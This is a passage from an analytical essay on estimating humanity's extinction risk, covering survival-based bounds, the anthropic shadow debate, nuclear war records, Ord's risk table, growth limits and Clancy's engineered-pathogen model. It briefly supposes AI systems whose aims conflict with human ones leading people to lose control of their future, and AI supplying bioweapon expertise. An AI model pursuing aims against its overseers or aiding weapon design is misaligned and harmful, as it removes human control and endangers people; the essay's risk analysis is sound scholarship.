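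He is right about the collapse of civilisation. The survival bound cannot support a claim about, say, the death of a tenth of humanity. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and on one estimate epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas, yet neither shows up in our species' record of survival. For extinction, however, the objection works only if modern fragility has raised the natural risk many times over, and humans would have caused that increase.

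### What eighty-one years without nuclear war can show

The record for nuclear weapons is much shorter. Nobody has used one in war since August 1945, which makes 81 years. If the yearly probability of nuclear war were a constant p, the chance of so long a peace would be (1 − p)^81. Setting this at 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6%

If the yearly probability of war were above 3.6%, a peace this long would have had less than a one in twenty chance of occurring, which makes 3.6% the upper limit at 95% confidence. The limit is 3.8% if the count starts in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and a war between nuclear powers became possible.

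The figure of 3.6% a year is an upper limit. At that rate, a nuclear war within 20 years would be more likely than not, but a yearly probability of zero fits the record even better. The record also hardly distinguishes between the probabilities people argue about, since 81 years without a nuclear war are only about twice as likely at 0.1% a year as at 1%.

Comparing ceilings can mislead even more. At the same 95% confidence, 200,000 years of survival imply a natural extinction rate of at most 1 in 67,000 a year. The 81 years since 1945 give a ceiling about 2,400 times higher for any cause of extinction that first arose that year. The gap comes entirely from the second record being shorter and therefore weaker evidence, so it would be just as wide if the new cause were harmless.

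People sometimes want a best estimate instead of a ceiling, and the traditional tool for this is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened in s of n years, the rule puts the probability that it happens in the next year at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

For nuclear war since 1945, Laplace's rule gives a yearly probability of 1/83, or 1.2%. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every yearly probability from 0 to 100% is equally credible. Each year without nuclear war makes the lower values more credible, and 1.2% is the average of all the values, weighted by their updated credibility.

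The estimate depends heavily on that starting point. The rule would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in the first year, and it still gives a 55% chance over the next century. Someone who started by treating all annual probabilities up to 1% as equally likely, and ruled out anything higher, would now estimate about 0.4% a year from the same 81 years. The rule would also give a 1.2% chance that the Eiffel Tower will fall down next year, if one looked only at the years since 1945 and ignored everything engineers know about it. Such an estimate can serve as a placeholder until there is better evidence, but it cannot show that the danger is high.

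Better evidence has to concern how wars start and what they would do. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer one such calculation, based on President John F. Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction by blocking out sunlight and ruining harvests, his lower figure would imply a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction for that year, more than four times the bound of 1 in 14,000.

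They compare a single bad year with a long-run average. Spread over the 81 years since 1945, the risk of 1962 comes to about 1 in 243,000 a year. This is below every bound based on fossils of *Homo sapiens* and exceeds only the two tightest bounds, 1 in 255,000 from the split from the Neanderthals and 1 in 870,000 from the origin of the genus. So even if both inputs are right, the example doesn't show that the nuclear age as a whole has been more dangerous than nature. Both inputs are also uncertain, because Kennedy was giving a judgement under pressure and the one in a thousand is a supposition. *Extinction of the human species* describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly and reports wide disagreement about its effects on the climate. One team estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, while another expects much less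 soot and a milder outcome.

A more basic worry about reasoning from survival, whether over 81 years or 200,000, is that nobody would be here to count the years if a disaster had killed everyone.

### The anthropic shadow

An observation selection effect is a distortion of the evidence that arises because only survivors can collect it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) proposed a simple model in which this effect makes the past look safer than it was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) developed the model and named it after the region of possible history that would have left no one to observe it.

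The model has one possible catastrophe, such as an eruption on the scale of Toba. Let P be the chance that it happens in a given period and Q the chance that humanity survives if it does. Suppose that P is 50% and Q is 10%, and imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth. The eruption strikes 500 of them, and people survive on only 50 of those. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, this leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50 have an eruption in their past. In symbols, the share of surviving planets with an eruption is

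PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

The survivors find an eruption on one planet in 11, although the true chance was one in two. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates from the historical record would be too low by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as Q, the chance of surviving an eruption, falls to zero, so they argue that we should have no confidence in such estimates for an event that nobody could survive.

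If they are right, the past may have been far more dangerous than its record suggests, and the claim that the present is worse loses much of its support. The effect would apply mainly to asteroid impacts, very large eruptions, exploding stars and extreme solar flares, to the extent that scientists estimate their frequency from traces on Earth. It would hardly affect estimates of the risk from a passing star or black hole, which astronomers base on surveys of the sky.

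Ćirković and colleagues plot the known impact craters by age and size as a possible illustration of the anthropic shadow. The plot has no large young craters, as we would expect if the impacts that form them left no one alive to observe them. However, this gap is weak evidence for the effect, because large impacts are rare anyway. If an asteroid at least 5 km across strikes once every 6 million years on average, there is an 85% chance that none struck in the last million years, even without an anthropic shadow.

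Before the 2010 paper, Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) sought a bound on the risk that would hold even if survival were worthless as evidence. It considered events that would permanently sterilise or destroy a planet. The most difficult case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or observe its effects elsewhere.

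They used the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such catastrophes were frequent, few regions of space would have stayed intact that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. Write f(t) for the rate at which habitable planets formed at time t, and τ for the average time between sterilising events. The formation dates that observers find should then be distributed in proportion to

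f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

The time that intelligent life needs to evolve after a planet forms is very hard to estimate, but it multiplies every formation date by the same factor, so it cancels out. Using a model of planet formation for f(t), Tegmark and Bostrom find that τ is more than 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence and more than 1.1 billion at 99.9%. They estimate that uncertainties in their inputs could change these figures somewhat but not the basic result.

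Physicists had argued that particle accelerators must be safe because cosmic rays have caused more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. Ćirković and colleagues object that this argument ignores the anthropic shadow. Tegmark and Bostrom's bound does not depend on this argument. Since nature produces the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, the bound implies that accelerators pose a yearly risk of at most one in a trillion.

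Their bound does not apply to a catastrophe that killed every human but left the planet habitable, or to nuclear war or engineered diseases. It therefore can't replace the survival bound for most of the dangers people have in mind.

### How large the bias could be

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled this worry. They assume that after *Homo sapiens* appears, it must still develop the ability to study its own past, for instance through language, writing and science. They then ask how strongly a 200,000-year record of survival counts against a high extinction rate, given that the species survived at least until it had this ability. The answer depends on how long the ability takes to develop, and they try four versions of the model.

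In the simplest, one chance event is enough, such as a mutation that makes language possible, and it is equally likely in every year. When the event usually comes quickly, the original bound hardly changes. When it is extremely slow on average, the likelihood of a rate m becomes

(1 + mt) × e^(−mt)

Under this formula, the bound of 1 in 87,000 loosens to about 1 in 51,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 loosens to 1 in 12,000. The bias therefore stays within a factor of two no matter how rare the event is.

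Survivorship bias in the estimate stays small because a high risk of extinction would leave survivors with short histories. Suppose that a species takes a million years on average to become able to study its past, but usually dies out within a thousand. Almost every such species disappears before it can study anything. The few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years on average, and would find a record of about that length. The human record is at least 200,000 years long, which a high extinction rate can't easily explain, even among lucky survivors.

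In two other versions, the event becomes more likely over time, perhaps because populations grow or because several steps have to happen in sequence. Both allow more bias because they make the event less likely to happen early. But a record of about 200,000 years would be typical at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 only if the parameters were extreme. In the version with a rising rate, the chance of reaching the stage within 10,000 years would have to be less than one in a trillion.

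In the fourth version, the time a species needs to produce observers is fixed at τ rather than random. The likelihood then becomes e^(−m(t − τ)), so only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ is 195,000 years, the effective record is 5,000 years long, and the bound at a relative likelihood of one in ten loosens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 2,200 a year. If τ is the full 200,000 years, the record provides no information about the rate.

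Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it implausible that science had to take a fixed time to arrive. At a yearly extinction rate of 1 in 10,000, humans would have had a 1 in 485 million chance of surviving 200,000 years. Anyone who accepts that humans were that lucky should also accept that science could have arrived early by luck, unless they think that was even less likely. The archaeology also suggests that the pace was not fixed. Art and advanced tools appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour spread through Europe and western Asia. This shows only that the timing of some early steps varied, not that science could have arrived within 10,000 years.

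### The argument that there is no bias

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas denies that the shadow calls for any correction. Thomas starts from the principle that people should believe what their evidence supports, whether or not they could easily have had different evidence. A 2022 forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, had reached a similar view more tentatively, and its author warned that they might well be missing something.

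To illustrate the disagreement with numbers, suppose that exactly one great eruption occurred in 11 equal periods of history, and that humanity had a 10% chance of surviving any such eruption, as before. We can compare two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption per period: 1 in 11, which matches the record, and 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

| What happened | Probability if the chance is 1 in 11 | Probability if it is 1 in 2 | Bayes factor |
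|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | 281 for the lower chance |
| There was exactly one eruption, given survival | 9.9% | 39% | 3.9 for the higher chance |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.05% | 72 for the lower chance |

Survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, because it is far more probable if they are. When survival is counted along with the record, the evidence favours the chance that matches the record. Someone who takes survival for granted looks only at the middle row and wrongly concludes that the true chance is much higher than the record suggests. Thomas compares this mistake to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor reads a test result without considering how common the disease is.

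The algebra confirms this for any numbers. If the chance of an eruption is p and there were k eruptions in n periods, the probability of that record together with survival is proportional to

p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) × Q^k

The deadliness of eruptions appears only in the last factor, which doesn't contain p, so it doesn't affect the comparison between different values of p. The extended model of Ćirković and colleagues uses the same expression, with uniform priors for the chance of a disaster and for its deadliness. The resulting average for the chance of a disaster is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. When they include survival in the evidence, their model therefore contains no correction for the anthropic shadow.

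Thomas uses a series of cases to examine whether people are entitled to count their own survival in this way. In the first, a man called Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. His dog may bark whenever it sees heads, but it happens to stay silent. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the silence gives him no further information about the coin. In the second, a Martian called Jill studies the history of the Earth, where a fatal eruption would have ended human life. Her own existence was never at stake, so she can treat eruptions as Jacob treats heads. In the third, a human called Jack has the same information about the Earth as Jill. The only important difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. That fact is equally probable whatever the chance of an eruption, so Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

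The step from Jill to Jack is sound here, because both already know that the Earth survived. Jill's own inference is weaker, since it requires that she didn't pick the Earth because it survived. Thomas gives the example of a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. Their age is no evidence about the diet, since he would have found centenarians whether or not it was healthy. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence that it is healthy.

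How strongly humanity's survival supports a low estimate of natural risk depends on what counts as the evidence. Suppose there are a million inhabited planets, and that half of them survive to the present if natural risk is low, but only one in a thousand if it is high. There are survivors in both cases, either 500,000 or 1,000, so people who learn only that some planet has survivors learn almost nothing about the risk. If they may instead treat the Earth as a particular planet that could have failed like any other, its survival favours the lower risk by a factor of 500.

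Thomas takes the second view. He thinks people should ordinarily match their expectations to the known chances, including when they reason about their own planet. He admits that this will be controversial. A person who knew every general fact about the world but not who they were might have to reason differently, because learning one's identity can favour hypotheses with fewer people in total, as in the doomsday argument. He replies that it would be unfortunate if ordinary reasoning about chance depended on how many people a coin toss might later bring into existence.

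An everyday case supports Thomas up to a point. Someone who has eaten tinned fish from the same factory every day for thirty years has good evidence that the fish is safe, although they couldn't have lived to observe that it was fatal. But this person existed before the first tin and could have died from eating it, whereas a natural disaster that wiped out humanity 100,000 years ago would have prevented anyone now alive from being born. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and so about whether that difference matters. Thomas has shown that the anthropic shadow doesn't follow from the probabilities alone, but his argument that there is no bias also needs his principle about chances.

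If he is right, even the fixed-time model contains no bias. People know both that humanity has lasted 200,000 years and that it has produced observers within that time. As long as natural disasters don't affect how quickly observers develop, the probability of both is a constant times e^(−mt), so the original bounds apply again. He makes the same point about vacuum decay, where counting survival as evidence raises Tegmark and Bostrom's 95% bound from 2.5 to about 4.5 billion years.

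A speaker can largely avoid the dispute by using the extinction rates of other mammals, most of which could have died out without preventing humans from existing. Jack and Jill would observe much the same rates, at most about 1 in 560,000 a year. If humanity's true natural extinction risk had been as high as 1 in 10,000 a year, something must have threatened early humans while largely sparing other mammals. A disease could have done that, but an asteroid or a giant eruption hardly could.

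## Showing that present conditions differ from the past

Humanity's long survival puts an upper limit on estimates of the natural risk of extinction, but not on estimates of the risk from hazards that people created only recently. Anyone who says that the danger is greater now therefore has to show a structural break, a change in the process that produces a risk, after which past frequencies no longer apply.

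### What an argument for a break needs

Suppose a village by a river has 300 years of flood records, and the water has never come above the doorsteps. A newcomer warns that the village is in more danger than ever because a company finished a dam upstream in 1990. She can describe a mechanism, since the dam could fail and release a whole lake at once, which no storm could do. She can also date the change and measure it, because the valley above the village now holds 40 million cubic metres of water and held almost none before 1990. And she can explain why the old safeguard is gone. Storms raised the river over a day or two, which gave people time to climb the hill, but water from a broken dam would arrive in minutes.

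If the villagers accept all this, they should stop relying on their flood records, but they still won't know how likely the dam is to fail. They would need the failure rate of similar dams to estimate this. If theirs were the first dam ever built, they would have to rely on engineers' judgement.

If a risk began recently, having survived it so far is also little evidence that it is low, as with the 81 years without nuclear war. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to shorter periods. Surviving the 50 centuries since the first cities and writing suggests that the risk per century is at most about 2%, while surviving the two centuries since the Industrial Revolution suggests only that it is at most about 50%.

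The measured change has to be in the world, not just in what people know about it. Ord's February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited* draws the same distinction for climate change. Efforts to cut emissions have made extreme warming less likely than it would otherwise have been. Climate scientists have also narrowed their estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would likely cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. This lowers the estimated risk of a catastrophe without changing the climate.

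Distance, slowness and limited power used to keep human violence from reaching everyone. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that each new technology extended the area people could affect, so misuse in any one country increasingly endangered the rest. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, considers this an early statement of the problem. Earlier dangers that took generations to spread also left people time to adapt, and few people had the power to do great harm even if they wanted to.

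The last of these safeguards can fail even if no one invents a new weapon. Ord pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that if a thousand or a million times as many people get the tools for some terrible act, the good behaviour of the few who had them before offers little reassurance. Suppose 1,000 people could have made a deadly pathogen at any time in the last 50 years and none tried. At 95% confidence, this record is compatible with a rate of up to one attempt per 16,700 people per year. If a million people gained the ability and behaved like the first thousand, there could be as many as 60 attempts a year.

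### Nuclear weapons and the power to destroy

Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that technology has for the first time given humanity "the capacity to destroy ourselves", while humanity's wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". Carl Sagan's "time of perils" is much the same diagnosis. Both thought human activity now threatens humanity's future more than nature does, and Ord dates the change to the arrival of nuclear weapons.

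Ord gives an example of how weak the remaining safeguards can be. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American warship dropped warning charges around the Soviet submarine B-59, which was out of radio contact. The captain thought war might already have begun and ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. The political officer agreed, which would have been enough on any of the other three submarines in the flotilla. But B-59 happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. Ord thinks a strike would most likely have led to full-scale nuclear war.

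Nuclear weapons changed the danger at a known date and through a clear mechanism, and they weakened the protection that distance and slowness once gave. This distinguishes the years since 1945 from earlier history, but it does not show that 2026 is more dangerous than 1962. Ord judged in 2024 that the war in Ukraine had made the nuclear danger markedly worse than anyone expected a few years earlier, though not as bad as during the Cuban crisis. The world's warhead stockpile had also been shrinking since 1986, although he expected it to grow again.

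Whether this break with the past includes a risk of extinction is a separate question. In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would rise too high for rain to wash it out, and the loss of sunlight could cause famine across much of the world. Humanity would go extinct only if the famine or something else killed the survivors everywhere. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the scientists now working on nuclear winter don't see how it could cause extinction, though Sagan had thought it could. New Zealand, for instance, is an unlikely target, and its people could do a lot of fishing.

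According to UA.News' *ШІ та ядерна війна можуть призвести до вимирання людства до 2100 року*, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* found that nuclear conflict followed by famine could cause human extinction within 75 years, though the probability is low.

By 2024, Ord knew of no scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to extinction, and of no solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that humanity has been able to destroy itself since the first nuclear weapons. He is still concerned, partly because future arsenals could be much larger and partly because a war could have effects that nobody has modelled. Scientists did not propose nuclear winter until 38 years after the first bombs, so they may have missed something else. The case that 1945 marked a break with the past is therefore strong if the outcome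 in question is the death of a large share of humanity, but much weaker if it is extinction.

### Ord's estimates of natural and total risk

Ord's best-known figures come from a table in *The Precipice* that Wiblin read out in the interview. They give the chance of any existential catastrophe, not only extinction, over the next hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
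|---|---|
| Exploding star | 1 in 1 billion |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1 million |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI with aims that conflict with human ones | 1 in 10 |
| Everything else (Wiblin's approximation) | 1 in 30 to 1 in 20 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

If the risks are independent, the separate estimates combine to between 16% and 17.5%, which agrees with the total of 1 in 6.

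Ord puts the natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 a century. Humanity's survival over 2,000 centuries supports only an upper limit of roughly 1 in 2,000 a century, so he also uses the survival of other species, which he told Clearer Thinking typically last about 10,000 centuries. Supervolcanic eruptions account for nearly all of his estimate. He leaves out natural pandemics because farming, cities and travel may have made them more dangerous.

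For nuclear war, he multiplies a 5% chance of a full-scale war this century by a 2% chance that it would end humanity's prospects, which gives 1 in 1,000. For AI, he multiplies a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. He says surveys of AI experts and the public support the 50%, and he bases the 20% on how difficult researchers are finding it to give AI systems human values. He rates the risk from engineered pandemics so far above that from natural ones because evolution favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill, while someone designing a weapon may be trying to kill everyone.

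The total also depends on how people respond. Ord expects them to recognize the danger and reduce it. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his estimate would be about 1 in 3 if people continued to mostly ignore the danger.

These figures put the total risk at about 1,700 times the natural risk, but they don't support a jump of that size in 1945. The risk from nuclear war, 1 in 1,000, is only ten times the natural risk and is below the upper limit of about 1 in 870 a century that human survival sets with modest confidence. Most of the total comes from engineered pandemics and AI. Ord said in 2020 that he didn't really think either could cause such a catastrophe the following year, so his figure of 1 in 6 was mainly a forecast of a future increase.

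It was also mainly a judgement, whereas the natural figure rests on data. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, first published in 2024, objects that such numbers for AI, unlike almost every other forecast policymakers see, do not come from a validated model or method. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, adds that the usual way to check a forecast, setting a deadline and waiting, is "not wholly satisfactory" for the death of all humans. Ord calls his numbers subjective estimates and does not expect readers to feel compelled to accept them. He gave them because words like "serious" could mean one in a million or one in ten.

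Estimates of natural risk also involve judgement. A supervolcanic eruption has about a 1 in 200 chance of happening in a century, so Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 existential risk from such eruptions implies that about one in 50 would destroy humanity's prospects, a share nobody has measured. Humanity's long survival suggests that he has not greatly underestimated it, but no comparable check exists for AI or engineered pathogens.

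The objection does not refute the claim that the risk is now higher. Even if the natural risk were as high as 1 in 870 a century and Ord's total were 140 times too high, the corrected total would still exceed the natural risk. Whether an error that large is plausible depends on how much informed people disagree.

Ord has not replaced these numbers. In his 2024 talk he said he had rounded them, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed much. He thought the climate risk had fallen and the nuclear risk had risen. Besides the war in Ukraine, he noted that New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, was due to expire in February 2026, and that the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn. He saw many changes affecting the risks from pandemics and AI, but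 no clear direction.

His later interviews deal mainly with AI. *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025) presents him as thinking the risk has gone from speculative to serious. In July, he told Wiblin (2026) that self-improving AI systems probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and that AI as general as human intelligence could easily be more than a decade away.

### Growth that cannot last

The economist Robin Hanson and the writer Holden Karnofsky have argued from economic growth that the present is unusual. In *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky writes that growth has been fairly steady for a few generations, but that over history as a whole it has sped up greatly and is now near its highest rate. He argues that growth cannot continue at this rate for another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not have enough atoms to support it.

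The arithmetic is easy to check. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, output would grow by a factor of

1.02^10,000 ≈ 10^86

The galaxy's stars and gas have a mass of roughly 10^11 suns, and the Sun contains about 10^57 atoms, which makes about 10^68 atoms. Each atom would have to support 10^18 times the output of today's world economy. Some versions of the argument put this figure above 10^19. That would require fewer than 10^67 atoms, about a tenth of the estimate here, but the conclusion would be the same.

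A similar calculation shows that growth at this rate must have begun recently. At 2% a year, output grows about a millionfold in 700 years. World output is now over 100 trillion dollars, so if it had grown this fast since 1326, it would have been about 100 million dollars that year. Divided among the several hundred million people then alive, that is less than a dollar each for the year, which is too little to live on.

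Output measures value, which can increase without using more matter. A better song, for example, uses no more atoms than a worse one. Growth could therefore continue for much longer than a count of physical goods would suggest, but it is hard to imagine people getting the value of a billion billion world economies from every atom.

A more serious reply is that growth is slowing. Clancy reports that the economist Chad Jones found that about half of the growth in American income per person since the 1950s came from temporary sources, such as rising education. Without them, growth would be about 1% a year, and 0.3% in the long run if it depends entirely on population growth. The economist Robert Gordon forecasts productivity growth of 1.2% a year from 2015 to 2040. The table applies these rates to total world output.

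| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Growth factor after 10,000 years | Years until output equals one present world economy per atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 10^86 | 7,900 |
| 1.2% | 58 years | 10^52 | 13,100 |
| 1% | 70 years | 10^43 | 15,700 |
| 0.3% | 231 years | 10^13 | 52,300 |

Slower growth postpones the limit, but even 50,000 years is short compared with the 200,000 or more that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Growth at the present rate must therefore be brief on that scale, though it could continue for many more centuries. At 2% a year, output would take 79 centuries to reach one present world economy per atom, and this arithmetic gives no reason to think the twenty-first century is more dangerous than the thirtieth.

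Unusual growth implies unusual danger only with a further premise. One candidate is that dangerous inventions arrive in step with growth, so that each doubling of output adds roughly the same risk. A century of 2% annual growth would then carry about 20 times the technological risk of a century of 0.1% growth. The ratio would be about 10 with 1% growth and 3 with 0.3% growth. On this premise, slower growth weakens the case for a break with the past but doesn't remove it.

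The premise is doubtful, because growth also pays for protection. Ord notes that no vaccine before Covid had taken less than ten years to develop, but several were ready within a year of that outbreak. Clancy describes a model by Jones in which people who grow richer give up some further growth for a better chance of survival. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, a larger economy is more dangerous in any given year, but faster growth can still reduce the total risk because society sooner becomes rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

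Karnofsky expects stagnation, an even faster explosion of growth, or collapse, and only collapse is a disaster by definition. His argument gives good reason to distrust long-run forecasts based on recent decades. But it doesn't identify a mechanism of destruction or a date more exact than the last few centuries, so it can't show that the present danger is unprecedented without a separate argument about particular technologies.

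### How to model a break

Clancy, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built such an argument into a model of engineered pathogens. He wanted to know whether speeding up science would do more good than harm, since it would bring both cures and new weapons sooner. In his model, small groups, or even individuals, may become able to design viruses far deadlier than natural ones. He cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that the main barrier to biological weapons has been a lack of research skill, not materials. AI could lower that barrier by supplying some of the missing expertise.

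The model has two periods. In the first, world population changes each year by a factor of 1 + s, where s is the ordinary growth rate. Once the dangerous period begins, the factor becomes

(1 + s)(1 − d)

where d is the added yearly chance that a person dies because of the new technology. Clancy calls this second period the "time of perils", but he means only the danger from engineered pathogens. He assumes that the added risk then stays constant until civilisation changes in some major way.

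He could not estimate d from past frequencies, so he took it from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. He used answers to the relevant questions from up to 89 superforecasters (people with a strong record in short-term forecasting) and 14 experts on biological security. Both groups debated the questions before giving their final answers.

The experts' median answers put the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity at 1.22% by 2030 and 8% by 2050. Spread over the years in between, this gives a rate of about 0.18% a year until 2030, and then

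1 − ((1 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.0122))^(1/20) ≈ 0.35%

a year until 2050. Clancy then adjusted the forecasts for the chance that civilisation would change so much in the meantime that old trends no longer applied. To turn pandemics into deaths, he assumed that those killing 1% to 10% of people would kill 2% on average, and that larger ones short of extinction would kill 20%. Finally, he looked for a single upward step in the risk that would be consistent with the answers.

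| Yearly risk from engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person dies, first period | 0.0020% | 0.0075% |
| Chance that a person dies, second period | 0.0041% | 0.0460% |
| Chance of human extinction, first period | About 0 | 0 |
| Chance of human extinction, second period | 0.0002% | 0.0228% |
| Start of the second period | About 2038 | About 2037 |

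The risk of death thus doubles on the superforecasters' figures and rises sixfold on the experts'. Clancy compares the increase with Covid deaths in 2021, which he rounds to 0.1% of humanity. The increase would be like an extra pandemic of that size every 48 years according to the superforecasters, or every 2.5 years according to the experts.

Whether engineered pathogens alone would be more dangerous than nature depends on which extinction rate is used. The experts' rate is about 1 in 44 per century, close to Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and far above every ceiling on natural risk based on the survival of *Homo sapiens* in the fossil record. The superforecasters' rate is 1 in 5,000 per century, twice Ord's estimate of the natural risk but well below the ceiling of 1 in 870. It is also about 170 times lower than his 1 in 30, although some of that gap may arise because he includes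 the permanent collapse of civilisation. Errors large enough to overturn his comparison with natural risk are therefore quite possible.

The model also cannot show that a break will happen, because Clancy assumed one when he fitted a step to the forecasts. He calls the evidence for a break weak, since most of the changes in the yearly rates are much smaller than the spread of opinion among the forecasters. The experts' yearly rate for natural pandemics also rose by half, from 0.14% before 2030 to 0.21% in the two decades after. Whatever caused that rise may also explain part of the near-doubling for engineered pandemics. Among superforecasters, the natural rate fell slightly while the engineered rate rose by half, which fits the idea of a break better, but these changes were tiny.

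Clancy allows for another kind of break, after which nobody can use past trends to forecast the effects of a policy. He puts its chance at 2% a year, mostly because of AI. He also includes 0.3% for a major economic break, because the economist Thomas Philippon found only one, in the 1930s, since the Industrial Revolution, which Clancy dates to 1700. At 2% a year, there is an even chance that the past will stop being a reliable guide within about 34 years, so anyone using the model should not extend its yearly rates over many centuries.

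The forecasts behind the model are four years old and predate the public release of ChatGPT. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO) is newer and uses AI systems to make its forecasts. Harford reports that these systems put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, or about 0.37% a year, and the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people by then at less than 5%. AIRO also forecasts smaller losses from AI, starting at a thousand lives or a billion pounds, so people can check some of its predictions without waiting for a catastrophe. However, the figures Harford gives do not separate out engineered pathogens, so they cannot simply replace the rates in Clancy's model.

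## Answering the objection that our own time is unlikely to be special

Even after a speaker has described, dated and measured a new danger, a sceptic may object that humanity has lived through a great many periods and may live through vastly more, so an argument that singles out the present is probably mistaken somewhere. MacAskill has developed this objection furthest, but his version is about influence and needs some adjustment before it applies to danger. By influence he means the expected good that a person can do with a unit of resources.

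### The argument from base rates

MacAskill tests the claim that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He suggests defining "among the very most influential" as being among the million most influential.

His first premise is Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, that people should think themselves equally likely to be anyone in the population before looking at any evidence about their own position. If n people ever live, each should start with a probability of m/n of being among the m most influential. Similarly, a person in Scotland who knows nothing relevant about his own wit should put his chance of being one of the country's 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million.

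The second premise is that the future may be enormous. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, which at only a billion people per century leaves room for 10,000 trillion more. If humanity settled one in a thousand of the galaxy's stars at that density, a trillion trillion people would follow, and the prior would be one in a million trillion. Even with only 100 trillion people to come, it is

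1 million / 100 trillion = 1 in 100 million

The last step is to ask how strong the evidence would have to be. Raising 1 in 100 million to 10% takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million. MacAskill rounds this to 10 million. (A footnote in his chapter defines the Bayes factor as what are really the posterior odds, but the argument doesn't depend on the slip.)

For comparison, he notes that a randomised trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, gives a factor of about 3, and that statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". The case for a time of perils or value lock-in consists of informal arguments about the future that few outsiders have examined in depth. He doubts that these arguments deserve much more weight than one good trial, let alone three million times as much.

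### Why faulty reasoning may explain the conclusion better

A claim with a tiny prior can still be credible. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet people rightly believe what they see when someone deals the cards face up. If the cards came out in perfect order, they would suspect that nobody had shuffled the pack, because that explanation is plausible and makes the perfect order likely. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when it has this kind of alternative explanation. He thinks the hinge of history claim is fishy because people tend to overrate the events around them and could easily arrive at the claim through poor reasoning.

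He put numbers on this in an earlier blog post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). Suppose that people at the hinge of history would certainly have apparent evidence of it, and that people in one of the last hundred centuries had equally convincing evidence and were wrong. The Bayes factor is then at most

1 / 0.01 = 100

which lifts a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill thought one century in a hundred a conservative guess, since the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars could all have looked decisive at the time. Taking everything together, he put the probability of the claim at between 0.1% and 1%, but he called this range made-up and unstable.

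The cap of 100 applies to the general impression that one's own time is pivotal, and more specific evidence can exceed it. No earlier century contained weapons that could destroy most of another continent's cities within hours, so nobody in the sixteenth century could have raised a false alarm based on observing them. People could still misjudge what the weapons imply, and the Bayes factor depends on how often they make that kind of mistake.

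### The average of 1/N

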